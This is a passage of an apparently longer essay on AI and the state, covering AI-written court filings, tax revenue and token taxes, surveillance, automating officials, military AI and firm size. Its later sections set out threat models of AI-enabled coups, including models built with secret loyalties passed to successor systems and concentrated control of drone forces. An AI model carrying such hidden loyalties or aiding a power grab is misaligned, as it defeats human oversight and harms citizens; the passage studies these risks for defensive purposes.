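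The extra suits mean more work for the courts. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Entries include motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Entries per case rose by only 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, so most of the growth came from the increase in cases. Cases took no longer to finish, so the courts seem to have absorbed the work so far, although these data cannot show whether judges now spend less time on each decision.

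### Germany's social courts

Cases are easier to bring in Germany's social courts, which hear disputes about benefits and public insurance, because claimants seldom pay court costs and do not need a lawyer. In 2025, ordinary suits rose by 10% and applications for urgent rulings by 47%, according to a survey of the courts in Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026). In August 2026 the president of the Federal Social Court warned that urgent cases written with AI could block the justice system (Rath, *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, 2026).

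One court has published enough detail to test that warning. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) attributes a jump in urgent applications in the second half of 2025 largely to AI. Many came from people without lawyers. The texts were often extremely long and sometimes cited invented judgments.

| Duisburg social court | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | 9,570 | 10,850 |
| Urgent applications among them | 705 | 1,080 |
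| Completed cases | 11,275 | 10,375 |
| Cases pending at year's end | 10,831 | 11,305 |
| Judges (full-time equivalent) | 31.33 | 29.43 |
| Average length of an ordinary suit | 14.8 months | 13.65 months |

The court notes that its backlog grew by only 4.4% and that suits became shorter, but the average length counts only finished suits. The time needed to clear pending cases rose from 11.5 months at the 2024 pace to 13.1 months at the 2025 pace. New cases per judge also rose by 21%, so the strain is real, although part of that rise came from having fewer judges. The court had also received more cases in the past, with 13,343 in 2016.

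Changes in benefit policy also explain some of the rise. The Duisburg court attributes disputes over nursery assistants for disabled children, most of them urgent applications, to new rules at the authority that approves the funding. The social courts of Hesse, another German state, name economic strain first among the reasons for a rise of almost 20% in 2025 (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). Urgent cases against job centres rose by 125% nationally in the first seven months of 2026, and welfare groups quoted in Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) blame harsher decisions. Nobody can yet separate these causes from the use of AI, because the courts do not count AI-written filings. The federal government told the Bundestag that it had no concrete evidence of an increase in such filings, and heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court* adds that no systematic survey exists.

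Some of the additional work may correct official mistakes. German job centres decided 476,728 objections in 2025 and changed their original decision in 147,213 of them, or 31%, according to Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Citizen's benefits* (2026). In 42,303 cases the job centre had misapplied the law, and in many others the claimant had since supplied missing documents. If AI helps more people file such objections, officials will have more work, but some families will also receive money they were already legally entitled to.

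### Floods of comments, requests and claims

Other public bodies report similar problems. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Lewis Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which AI had apparently increased the number or complexity of requests enough to strain a service. Courts and legal services account for 19 cases, regulatory complaints for 10 and benefits for 9. Australia reported a wave of AI-written requests for government information. In Brazil, some people applied for disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates. German environmental consultations and Japan's energy consultation received large numbers of AI-written comments.

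The requests became longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. Some letters to German social courts were more than 4,000 pages long. In nearly all the cases, people used chatbots to write text and then submitted it themselves. Schmitz and colleagues found no clear sign yet of agents filling in government websites on their own. Officials would find such agents hard to notice, however, because a completed form looks the same whoever filled it in.

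The collection cannot show how common the problem is. The researchers started with 2,288 services and kept a case only if officials or another credible source blamed AI. Officials did so in 58 of the 84 cases kept. Schmitz and colleagues argue that so many separate bodies are unlikely to all be wrong. But officials read the same news, and those in an overloaded office may prefer to blame AI rather than their own staffing. Some of the increases also began before ChatGPT. On the other hand, the method misses any flood that nobody publicly connected with AI.

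### Fees, blocks and AI tools

Schmitz and colleagues judge the strain moderate so far and think governments can stop most floods. The quickest way is to make applying harder again, which governments did in 14 of the 84 cases. Japan blocked some internet addresses from its consultation, and Australia considered bringing back fees for information requests. In November 2026, taz reported that Germany's state justice ministers wanted measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including a fee.

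In theory, a fee discourages weak claims. If a benefit is worth €600, an applicant with a 30% chance of winning can expect €180 on average, while one with a 2% chance can expect €12. A €15 fee should deter only the second applicant. But a person who needs an urgent ruling to buy food may not have €15, even if their claim is strong. Fees also don't discourage long submissions, since an applicant pays the same for a 4,000-page letter as for a one-page letter.

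In 21 cases, the public body adopted its own AI. British planning authorities used it to analyse large numbers of comments, and Brazil used it to detect false medical certificates. German courts are testing Maki, software that helps judges handle large groups of similar lawsuits. Most of these tools perform one step of a longer process, and Schmitz and colleagues do not measure how much time they save. The Duisburg court shortened its ordinary suits after abandoning a system that had forced staff to keep every file twice, and it did not credit AI for the improvement.

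### Hammond's forecasts and events up to December 2026

Hammond dated his forecasts, so it is possible to compare some of them with what has happened.

| Hammond's forecast | Period | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI malware spreads by itself, and governments rush to nationalise computing power | 2024–2027 | People using AI tools have attacked many organisations, but five private companies owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025 |
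| AI-written messages flood Congress | 2028–2031 | AI-written comments already burden consultations in several countries |
| The best open models fall further behind closed ones | 2028–2031 | The lag was about four months in May, slightly more than in 2025 |
| AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts | 2032–2035 | Filings have risen sharply, but US federal cases take no longer |
| Tax revenue declines and audits collapse | 2032–2035 | Too early to judge |
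| The government hands most administration to contractors | 2036–2039 | Too early to judge |

Lawsuits began to surge at least six years before Hammond expected them to overwhelm the courts. There is little sign of the nationalisation he expected by 2027. His later forecasts extend beyond 2040, when he imagines America as a failed state with pockets of good government. These forecasts depend on agencies barely adapting for nearly two decades, and early signs of overload cannot show whether agencies will adapt.

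### How a shift to profits cuts revenue

Agencies need money to adapt, and Hammond expects AI to reduce it. A simple formula gives the share of national income that a government collects:

t_L × (1 − α) + t_K × α

Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, t_L is the average tax rate on labour and t_K is the average tax rate on capital. Each dollar that moves from wages to profits therefore costs the government t_L − t_K. Most rich countries tax labour at a higher rate than capital. In the average OECD country, income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mainly on wages, bring in about half of all tax revenue.

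Take a country with an income of 100 that taxes wages at 35% and profits at 15%.

| Situation | Wages | Profits | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 60 | 40 | 27 |
| 20 moves from wages to profits | 40 | 60 | 23 |
| The same shift, with profits taxed at 21.7% | 40 | 60 | 27 |
| The same shift, with total income 30% higher | 52 | 78 | 29.9 |

Revenue falls by about 15% if nothing else changes. A higher tax on profits or economic growth of a little over 17% can restore it. But growth helps less if companies record their profits abroad. In the last row, moving a third of the profits abroad would reduce revenue to 26, less than the government collected before AI. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, expect AI companies to move profits this way, because they can transfer ownership of software and other intangible assets to branches in low-tax countries. Government spending may also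 rise if many people lose their jobs.

Governments could raise taxes on the remaining wages, but only up to a point. Irwin and colleagues reproduce a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood (2025) for the largest share of national income that labour taxes can raise:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε × (1 − α))

The elasticity ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of national income when capital's share is 40%, 33% when it is 60%, and under 10% when it is 90%. These figures come from a model, and a capital share of 90% is far above current levels. Irwin and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows whether AI will cause mass unemployment.

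### Taxing consumption or tokens

Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying mainly on consumption taxes while people still consume most of what the economy produces. These taxes reach profits when their owners spend them, and they discourage investment less than taxes on capital do. If AI systems eventually used much of the economy's output themselves, governments would have to tax AI capital directly.

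In the example, a 27% tax on spending would raise 27 if people spent all their income, regardless of the split between wages and profits. But if the owners saved half of their 60, the tax would raise only 18.9 that year. Consumption taxes also take a larger share of income from poor households, which save little.

Irwin and colleagues propose a narrower consumption tax on tokens, the small pieces of text or other data that AI models process and companies use to calculate bills. A 10% tax would raise $0.10 on a $1 charge for AI. The country where the customer lives would collect the money, even if the data centre was abroad. The companies that own the data centres would check how many tokens an AI developer had sold. If they could not, the government would charge a standard amount for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the developer's systems. Irwin and colleagues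 say the first two methods still need research, so for now the tax would depend on inspections.

The token tax would probably not replace much of the revenue lost to automation. It applies only to final consumers, because taxing businesses' purchases could discourage investment, so an insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would not pay it. Suppose a clerk earned $50,000 and paid $17,500 in tax, and the AI that replaced her cost $5,000 a year. Even without the exemption, a 10% token tax would raise only $500. Taxing the insurer's extra $45,000 in profit at 15% would raise $6,750, which is far more but still much less than the clerk had paid.

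Companies could also avoid the tax by running open-weight models on their own machines. Irwin and colleagues treat this as an unsolved problem and suggest an international register of advanced chips. Such a register might reveal a large data centre but would probably miss small models on ordinary computers.

One alternative is to tax the number of calculations a model performs. This would be easier to audit, but Irwin and colleagues object that revenue would halve if a developer found a way to generate the same text with half the calculations, while revenue from a token tax would not change. That is true of a fixed charge per token, but the tax they describe is a percentage of the bill, so its revenue would also fall if the developer passed the saving on to customers.

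Another objection is that high taxes can drive innovative companies abroad. Foreign governments may also retaliate, as when the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Irwin and colleagues would exempt smaller firms, delay the tax until AI profits are very large, and have groups of countries introduce it together. Delaying the tax protects innovation, but a government could then lose wage taxes for years before the new revenue arrives.

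### Poorer countries and the export of services

In the example, lost wages become profit in the same country, where the government can still tax it. A country that exports labour may lose both the wages and the profit. If an American bank replaces its call agents in Manila with a chatbot in a Virginia data centre, the profit appears outside the Philippines. The Philippine government then loses all the tax on those wages, not only the difference between the tax rates on wages and profit. The country also loses foreign currency that it needs for imports.

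Call centres are an early test of whether AI reduces employment. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the workforce data firm Revelio Labs, puts global call-centre employment 5.3% below its 2023 peak, but that total alone cannot show how much of the fall is due to AI.

The Philippine industry nevertheless grew in 2025, according to figures from its own association reported in The Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). If AI removes the simplest calls and companies send more of the remaining work to cheaper countries, employment in the Philippines can grow even as the global total shrinks. That growth would last only as long as Filipino workers remained better or cheaper than AI at the remaining work.

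Many of the poorest governments have less labour tax to lose. In much of sub-Saharan Africa, tax revenue is already very low, and many people work in farming or informal trade that officials hardly see. But this also makes formal export jobs valuable to the tax office, because employers keep wage records. A government that lost those jobs would find it hard to replace the revenue by taxing street traders.

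It is unclear whether poorer states will face the same floods of requests. Of the twelve countries Schmitz and colleagues searched, only Brazil was not rich. Offices that require people to appear in person have some protection, because software cannot do that for them, but they would lose it if they moved services online. Poorer states also usually have fewer trained staff to handle a surge.

Foreign ownership of AI infrastructure makes both problems harder to solve. Irwin and colleagues note that most poor countries have to rent advanced chips from abroad. A government that used AI to answer letters or select tax audits would therefore depend on a supplier that might raise its prices or withdraw. A token tax would give such a government a claim on AI sales to its residents. But to collect the tax, it would need usage records from data centres outside its jurisdiction, and a small country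 acting alone has little power to demand them.

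## How AI can strengthen governments

AI reduces the work of handling paperwork for officials as well as for the people who send it to them. Most governments have legal powers that they seldom use because they lack the staff. A tax office may have the right to inspect every café in a city but only enough inspectors to visit one in fifty. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect cheap AI labour to let governments use such powers much more fully. Some audits of small cafés now cost more than they bring in, and cheaper labour would make them worthwhile.

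Surveillance has traditionally required a lot of labour. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, roughly one for every 180 inhabitants, and a large network of informants. Software can now transcribe calls, match faces and search messages with far fewer people. Both democracies and autocracies have tried these tools. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) cites reports on a London police trial of live facial recognition and on facial recognition in Russia's subways.

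### Catching tax fraud in India and the United States

*Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in an Indian state that tested whether better detection brings in more tax. The researchers trained a model on several years of tax returns to find firms that existed only on paper. Inspectors visited firms the model had flagged, while a randomly chosen group was held back for comparison. The model was accurate, and the visits confirmed that flagged firms did not exist, but the inspections did not significantly increase cancelled registrations or recovered tax.

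The researchers give two reasons. One is selection bias, where the cases in a study differ systematically from the wider group. The other is that the model was hard to fit into the department, which, as Bullock and colleagues noted, had no clear process for acting on its warnings. The result doesn't rule out a small gain, and it comes from one department using an older kind of AI. But a more accurate model would not have removed the delay, which came after detection.

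India's tax data have been improving. Firms used to upload invoices by hand and often changed them weeks after a sale, according to ICSI, the professional body for India's company secretaries. A growing number must now register each invoice electronically as they issue it, which gives AI tools clean records to compare. ICSI's journal, Chartered Secretary (2026), credits these tools with raising revenue and reducing false claims for tax credits, though this is a practitioners' account, not a controlled trial. The journal also describes a conflict between the use of these tools and taxpayers' right to due process. A buyer can lose a tax credit because the seller failed to pay the tax, so a wrong or hasty decision may punish an honest firm for the seller's fault.

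In the United States, the Internal Revenue Service uses machine learning to choose which wealthy individuals, large partnerships and hedge funds to audit. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) also reports that an improved AI process helped the Treasury recover more than $375 million from cheque fraud in 2023. Taxpayers can use AI too. *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (2025) estimates that tax-minimisation schemes cost the US government over $600 billion a year, and describes an OpenAI model inventing a new scheme, although no model produced workable ones consistently. Models have improved considerably since. Tax offices could also use them to search for loopholes, but closing one usually takes a new law or court ruling.

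### Facial recognition and protest in China

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), the most careful measurement of AI's effect on political control, compares local unrest in China with police purchases of facial-recognition software. Its data include 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 and nearly 3 million government contracts, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*.

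Police bought more of this software in the quarter after local unrest. A simple comparison would therefore mislead, because the places with the most AI would also be the places most prone to protest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather to get round this problem. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain help to predict whether a protest happens in a given place. The researchers asked whether weather that favours protest had less effect where the police already owned more AI. Their main estimate is

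Effect of favourable weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × A

where A is the police's existing stock of AI, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. At an average stock, the effect is 0.92. At one standard deviation above average, it falls to 0.69, about a quarter less. Where police had built up both AI and high-resolution cameras, the corresponding reduction was more than half. Cameras without AI made no detectable difference.

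AI bought by agencies other than the police did not weaken the effect of the weather on protests. This counts against the explanation that well-run local governments both buy more technology and have fewer protests. The estimate for police AI is tentative, because it falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance in two of the four versions of the test.

Police forces that bought AI hired fewer people a year later, and more of their new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. Two years after its first police contract in a place with recent unrest, an AI firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, many for commercial customers. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting, so governments that cannot develop these systems may be able to buy them.

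Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. A quarter less unrest under favourable conditions still leaves a lot of unrest. PRIO's *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* similarly notes that the world's most digitally surveilled population still protests in the streets.

### False alarms and missed threats

Predictive policing can miss plotters or flag innocent people, and more cameras do not remove the trade-off between these errors. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (2026) points out that somebody must decide how suspicious a person has to look before the police act. Suppose 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning an uprising. A low threshold might catch 900 of them but also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 100,000 innocent people. A high threshold might flag only 1,000 innocent people but miss 600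 of the plotters. These numbers are invented, but rulers face this kind of trade-off whenever the people they fear are rare.

Mass arrests of innocent people can create new opponents, while leniency leaves actual opponents free. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* therefore predicts that governments will tighten control and then loosen it abruptly, and gives China as an example. Better software reduces both kinds of error, but it cannot detect an intention that a person has not yet formed.

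Someone must also act on a correct warning. *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* (Lian, 2026) argues that autocrats still rely on enforcers who can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a political version of the problem in the Indian tax office, and governments that want to solve it have a reason to automate enforcement too.

### Replacing officials who might refuse

Dictators have long had to choose between loyal subordinates and competent ones, because a general who can win a war can also lead a coup. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) summarises an essay by Gunitsky and Bruce Schneier on how AI might spare them this choice. A ruler could use AI to watch officials more closely or to replace them.

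China's Zero Trust system compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. In 2019 local governments began withdrawing it under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. Officials seem to have wanted the warnings stopped because they were effective, whereas the Indian department had no routine for using its model.

Replacing officials with AI would remove that resistance. In 2025 Russia's digital development minister said AI could do the work of half the country's officials. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Democracies are automating as well. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) cites a Breaking Defense report from April that Pentagon staff had built 100,000 AI agents for use on unclassified networks. These are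 plans and counts of software, not measures of how much work the agents do or how well they do it.

Many official decisions require judgement, which officials can use to resist orders. A clerk may deliberately lose a dissident's file, and a police officer may refuse to fire on a crowd. Davidson and colleagues worry most about automating bodies that check the government, such as electoral commissions. Automation could also reduce bribery and favouritism, since software has no need for money and owes no favours to relatives. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) calls ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency".

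### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument from officials to the whole population. It holds that states have served their citizens partly because they needed them. A government funded by income tax gains when its people are productive. It needs workers with some education, soldiers willing to fight and officials who will carry out the law. Even as autocracies, South Korea and Taiwan invested in schools and the rule of law, and both later became democracies.

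If AI did most of the work, a government would depend less on its citizens. A policy that reduced wages by 10% would cost a government 8% of its revenue if it got 80% of that revenue from taxing wages, but only 1% if it got 10% that way. Elections would continue, but the government would lose less by ignoring voters between them. AI could also predict protests and strengthen the police, so citizens might lose their last means of pressure at the same time. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each agency can automate for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival country.

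Kulveit and colleagues compare this future with "rentier states", which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Such governments need less tax from their people and can buy the loyalty of powerful families and the army. But resource income does not have the same effect everywhere. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. Established parties, courts and unions may protect citizens whose labour has lost value, at least for a time. Many Western democracies also kept up social spending after they ended conscription.

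The oil comparison may be too mild in one respect, because oil states still need human police, soldiers and clerks, whom AI could also replace. Little of this has happened so far. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour has received about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and they forecast what would follow if that share collapsed.

### The rifleman and the robot

*Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that aristocracies could supply expensive armoured horsemen, but guns made large numbers of ordinary men decisive, so rulers needed popular support to win wars. The essay suggests that mass-produced smart weapons could end the need for that support. An unpopular government might still be able to produce them, and robots might obey orders that human soldiers would refuse.

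Several readers of the essay disputed its account of history. One noted that longbowmen, pikemen and guns had clearly challenged mounted knights by about 1500, yet democracy came centuries later. Another argued that rulers share power with skilled soldiers who can organise, not with interchangeable ones. Athens depended on its heavy infantry and, as a third reader added, on the trained rowers of its warships. If so, a drone pilot could be as hard to ignore as an Athenian rower, unless the drones fly themselves. The history of mass armies does not settle the dispute, because the evidence linking conscription to the vote rests mostly on timing.

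Other replies argue that even after robots destroy an army, a modern economy produces little for a ruler whose subjects will not cooperate, and insurgents can sabotage mines and power lines. The essay's defenders answer that a ruler with robot workers needs only the mines. Their critics doubt that any number of machines could protect a mine from a hostile population unless the ruler was prepared to kill or expel everyone nearby. One participant concluded that the disagreement depends on whether the ruler would be willing to do this. Automation makes such killing easier because it replaces soldiers who might refuse.

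### AI in the armies of Ukraine, Israel and the United States

Armies have so far used AI mainly to process information and choose targets. Ukraine used it in the drone raid on Russian bombers in June 2025. Journalists reported in 2024 that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in Gaza to mark tens of thousands of Palestinians as suspected militants. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) cites an NBC News report that the US military used AI to help plan air attacks on Iran. Britain has tried language models for training and intelligence, according to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), and China has made AI in military planning a national priority.

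These cases suggest that AI helps most where an army already has a lot of information and the weapons to act on it. A rebel group could download a good model, but it would have fewer satellite images and no bombers. That fits ACLED's finding that government forces take part in most recorded political violence. The companies that supply the models and data have also gained influence. AI's contribution to any of these campaigns is hard to judge, because the armies also had better aircraft, drones and intelligence, and they keep the details secret.

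Finding more targets has not produced quick political victories. Strachan argues that drones, aircraft and missiles have helped bring about a stalemate in Ukraine. The American and Israeli operation of 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several other senior officials at the outset, but the regime survived. Sophia Mahroug's *Iran: Anatomy of a Power at War* (2026) attributes this partly to the regime having decentralised its structures in advance, so that it could continue without its leaders. A government that automates its army under one central command would be doing the opposite.

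### Fewer people to persuade in a coup

Soldiers who can refuse orders make it harder to seize control of an army. Suppose a plotter needs 100 officers to cooperate, and each has a 5% chance of refusing in a way that stops the plot. If they decide independently, the chance that all 100 cooperate is about 0.6%. With ten officers it is 60%, and with one it is 95%. Real officers don't decide independently, because they watch each other. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026) cites research by Naunihal Singh that treats a coup as a coordination problem, in which units often join whichever side they expect to win. Even so, a plot is less likely to be stopped by a refusal if it needs fewer people to cooperate.

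*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how the number of people who control a military force could shrink. One pilot can already direct several drones in place of other human pilots. The next step is a lead machine that receives a general order, such as suppressing air defences in one sector, and divides the work among a swarm of drones. If armies automate one level of command after another, a few people at the top will eventually control the whole force. A hacker, a disloyal commander or a faulty AI system could then turn much of it against the government.

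Davidson and colleagues describe three ways AI could make a coup easier. Leaders could openly demand AI systems that obey them personally, and a president who is also commander-in-chief would have a plausible reason to ask. Someone, most likely the head of an AI company whose systems design their own successors, could also build in a secret loyalty. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached the army's systems. Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or weapons design. The army would not need to be fully automated, because a few battalions have historically been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

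All three dangers require AI much more capable than what existed when Davidson and colleagues wrote. Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup at about 10% over 30 years, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*. In *Paths to extreme power concentration*, the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026) gives a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that AI far beyond human ability arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Routes led by a company head account for only about 8 of those 23 percentage points, mainly because a government can see a company becoming too powerful and stop it. Both figures are personal judgements, although nonplus also uses a simple model built from more detailed guesses.

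In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) argues that seizing military power is much harder than many people in AI safety assume. Steckler is disputing scenarios in which AI systems rebel on their own. The objection applies less strongly to human plotters inside a government, because they would start with legal authority and access to its forces.

### Dependence on engineers and suppliers

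Even a ruler who fears no coup may come to depend on the engineers who run the government's AI systems, and they are hard to supervise. Gunitsky calls these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who came to choose emperors. The engineers could delay an alert or hide a threat without the ruler noticing. Russia gave technology workers deferments from conscription and help with mortgages when many began to leave after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

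Most autocracies will have to rent the best AI from abroad. OpenAI and Oracle will operate the large data centre planned for Abu Dhabi, so American companies subject to American law will run part of the Emirates' automated state. In June 2026 an American export-control order barred all foreigners from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A ministry that had replaced its staff with one of those models would have had to find a substitute at once.

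The United States depends on its suppliers too. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* recounts how the Department of Defense labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a designation normally reserved for foreign adversaries. The company sued, calling the designation unlawful retaliation. The dispute shows that a powerful government can pressure a supplier but may also need something the supplier can withhold. Using several suppliers reduces this risk, unless their systems all rely on the same chips or contain the same flaw.

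### Safeguards and their weak points

Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help anyone insert secret loyalties into a model. Independent auditors would inspect the models, their training data and the code, while security measures would apply to senior executives as well as outsiders. Governments would buy military AI from several developers and ensure that no single person could direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would also share their most useful capabilities with legislators, auditors and other parts of government, so that no small group had exclusive access to them.

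Torges recommends codes that authenticate orders, limits on how much of a force any one command post can reach, and a second person's approval for major decisions. Some of these measures have a precedent in nuclear weapons. Commanders have good reason to accept the first two, which protect their control from hackers and enemies, but they often resist the third because it restricts them.

Davidson and colleagues admit that a determined leader could remove many of the safeguards. But they argue that governments cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service by themselves, and that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity arose. The first argument is less reassuring given the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic and the scope of Anthropic's rules for Claude, its AI model. The rules compare Claude's right to refuse to a soldier's right to refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters,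 but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* notes that they do not apply to the models the company supplies to the military.

Programming a machine to refuse illegal orders is also difficult. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the courts may disagree about which orders are legal, and a weapon that refuses a lawful order could lose a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether anyone should build a weapon so dangerous that its makers are afraid to let it disobey. It suggests that countries might instead insist that their adversaries keep humans in control. Countries would need a way to verify this, since an adversary that secretly removed its human operators might be able to act faster in battle.

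Sharing capabilities widely creates a different risk, because a model that helps a legislature watch the president might also help criminals or rebels. Davidson and colleagues would therefore give only vetted groups access to the most dangerous capabilities. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* adds that dividing control helps only if no single coalition can disable every means of recovery.

It also considers a gradual consolidation of power more plausible than a coup. An elected leader could use AI to enforce old laws selectively against opponents, replace officials as they retire and give the security services better tools, with each step lawful at the time. An AI system trained to obey the law would have no clear point at which to refuse, especially if the leader's party could change the law.

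## Whether companies become smaller, larger or more like governments

Governments that replace officials with AI will mostly buy it from companies, and AI may change the size and power of those companies too. Under Ronald Coase's theory of the firm, which Hammond applied to the state, AI could make companies either smaller or larger.

### Why companies exist and where they stop growing

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asked why people work for companies if prices can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out the relevant prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. An employer replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. This suits an employer who does not yet know exactly what work they will need next month.

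Organising work inside a company also has a cost, which Coase expected to rise as the company grew. Managers find it harder to direct distant or dissimilar activities, and they put more people and machines to the wrong use. A company therefore grows until organising one more task internally costs as much as buying it from outside.

Suppose a company must spend $1,000 to find, hire and check an outside supplier for each task, on top of the price of the work. Supervising the first task inside the company costs $10, the second $20, and so on. The company does the first 100 tasks itself and buys the rest. In general, it does m / s tasks itself, where m is the cost of finding, hiring and checking a supplier and s is the amount by which the cost of supervision rises with each task.

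| Effect of AI | Cost of a contract (m) | Rise in supervision cost per task (s) | Tasks kept inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,000 | $10 | 100 |
| Contracts 80% cheaper | $200 | $10 | 20 |
| Supervision 80% cheaper | $1,000 | $2 | 500 |
| Both 80% cheaper | $200 | $2 | 100 |
| Contracts 80% cheaper, supervision 50% cheaper | $200 | $5 | 40 |

Whether AI makes companies larger or smaller depends on whether the cost of managing work inside a company falls faster than the cost of buying it from outside. Coase made the same point about the telephone, which helped managers direct distant branches but also deal with outside suppliers.

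Coase measured a company by the transactions it organises, not by its staff. If a company with 100 people doing 100 tasks grew to the 500 tasks in the third row, and needed only one employee for every ten tasks, its staff would fall to 50 while its work grew fivefold. A fall in headcount is therefore poor evidence that companies are shrinking in Coase's sense.

### The case for small companies

Founders used to hire people partly because nobody has all the skills a business needs. In Noahpinion's *Will AI make companies outsource more, or less?*, Noah Smith thinks AI can now supply many of the missing skills, from writing software to planning a marketing campaign. AI can also check a contractor's reputation and monitor the work, which makes outsourcing cheaper. Smith cites a study of France in the 2000s, where companies that got broadband spent more on outside services and employed a narrower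 range of occupations.

*The Headless Firm* (2026) adds that knowledge now goes out of date faster, so a company pays more to keep a wide range of skills in-house. It predicts uneven effects, because a company cannot easily separate its main records and legal duties from the rest of its work. Hammond goes further in FAI's third essay and imagines three people building a company worth billions of dollars between 2032 and 2035.

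One company has already come close to that in sales. Matthew Gallagher started Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs through online consultations, from his home in September 2024 with $20,000 and no employees. According to PYMNTS's *Business Applications Jump 24% as AI Lowers Startup Costs*, it had sales of $401 million in its first full year and a profit of about $65 million, or 16.2%. Medvi presumably buys the work of doctors and pharmacists from outside, which would make it small in Coase's sense as well as in staff.

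Such companies may not last long. A rival can use the same AI models and many of the same suppliers, and a $65 million profit from a $20,000 start gives many people a reason to try. When starting a company costs so little, a founder needs something others cannot copy quickly, such as a trusted brand or a licence. Small companies are also easier targets for cyberattacks.

Smith also gives a reason why AI might make contracts more expensive. A fraudster can use it to invent a supplier with a website and satisfied customers, and detecting such fraud may take a costly model. Today's AI agents may also behave differently from month to month, so buyers might have to check them more than once. Companies would then prefer to keep work in-house, where trust costs less to establish. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, similarly expect agents to cut the costs of searching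 and contracting but also to congest markets and obscure prices.

*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) identifies another limit to outsourcing. A bank can pay an outside agent to assess loan applications, but the bank still has to defend the decisions to its customers and regulators, so it needs people who understand how the agent reached them.

### The case for giants

Coordination becomes harder as a company hires more people. Ten employees form 45 pairs who might need to talk, while 100 employees form 4,950. Employees also have their own aims and may hide information from their managers. *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (Dai, 2019) argues that copies of a single AGI would share the same values and could get the truth by asking each other, which would remove much of what stops companies from growing.

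The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that large companies' plans are also too complicated for any one person to understand, so even loyal workers would still have to communicate all that detail. Dai suggested running each division almost as a separate company, with a chief executive who steps in only when coordination is worth the trouble. Shah also pointed out that the law already prevents many mergers that companies want. Dai expected countries that allowed centralisation to outgrow those that did not. But Dai also recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, and called this a cautionary tale about predicting the future from theory.

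*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a model in which the economy might shift suddenly from many specialised companies to a few large ones working across a vast range of industries. Companies in the model can combine their capabilities or split them up. The shift happens once AI has made it cheap enough to hold many capabilities at once and different markets need enough of the same ones.

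Cheap supervision depends on AI that reliably does what its owner wants. Hadfield and Koh themselves warn that nobody can be sure what today's agents are optimising for. If managers must check every important decision an agent makes, supervision may remain expensive, and Coase's limit will still apply.

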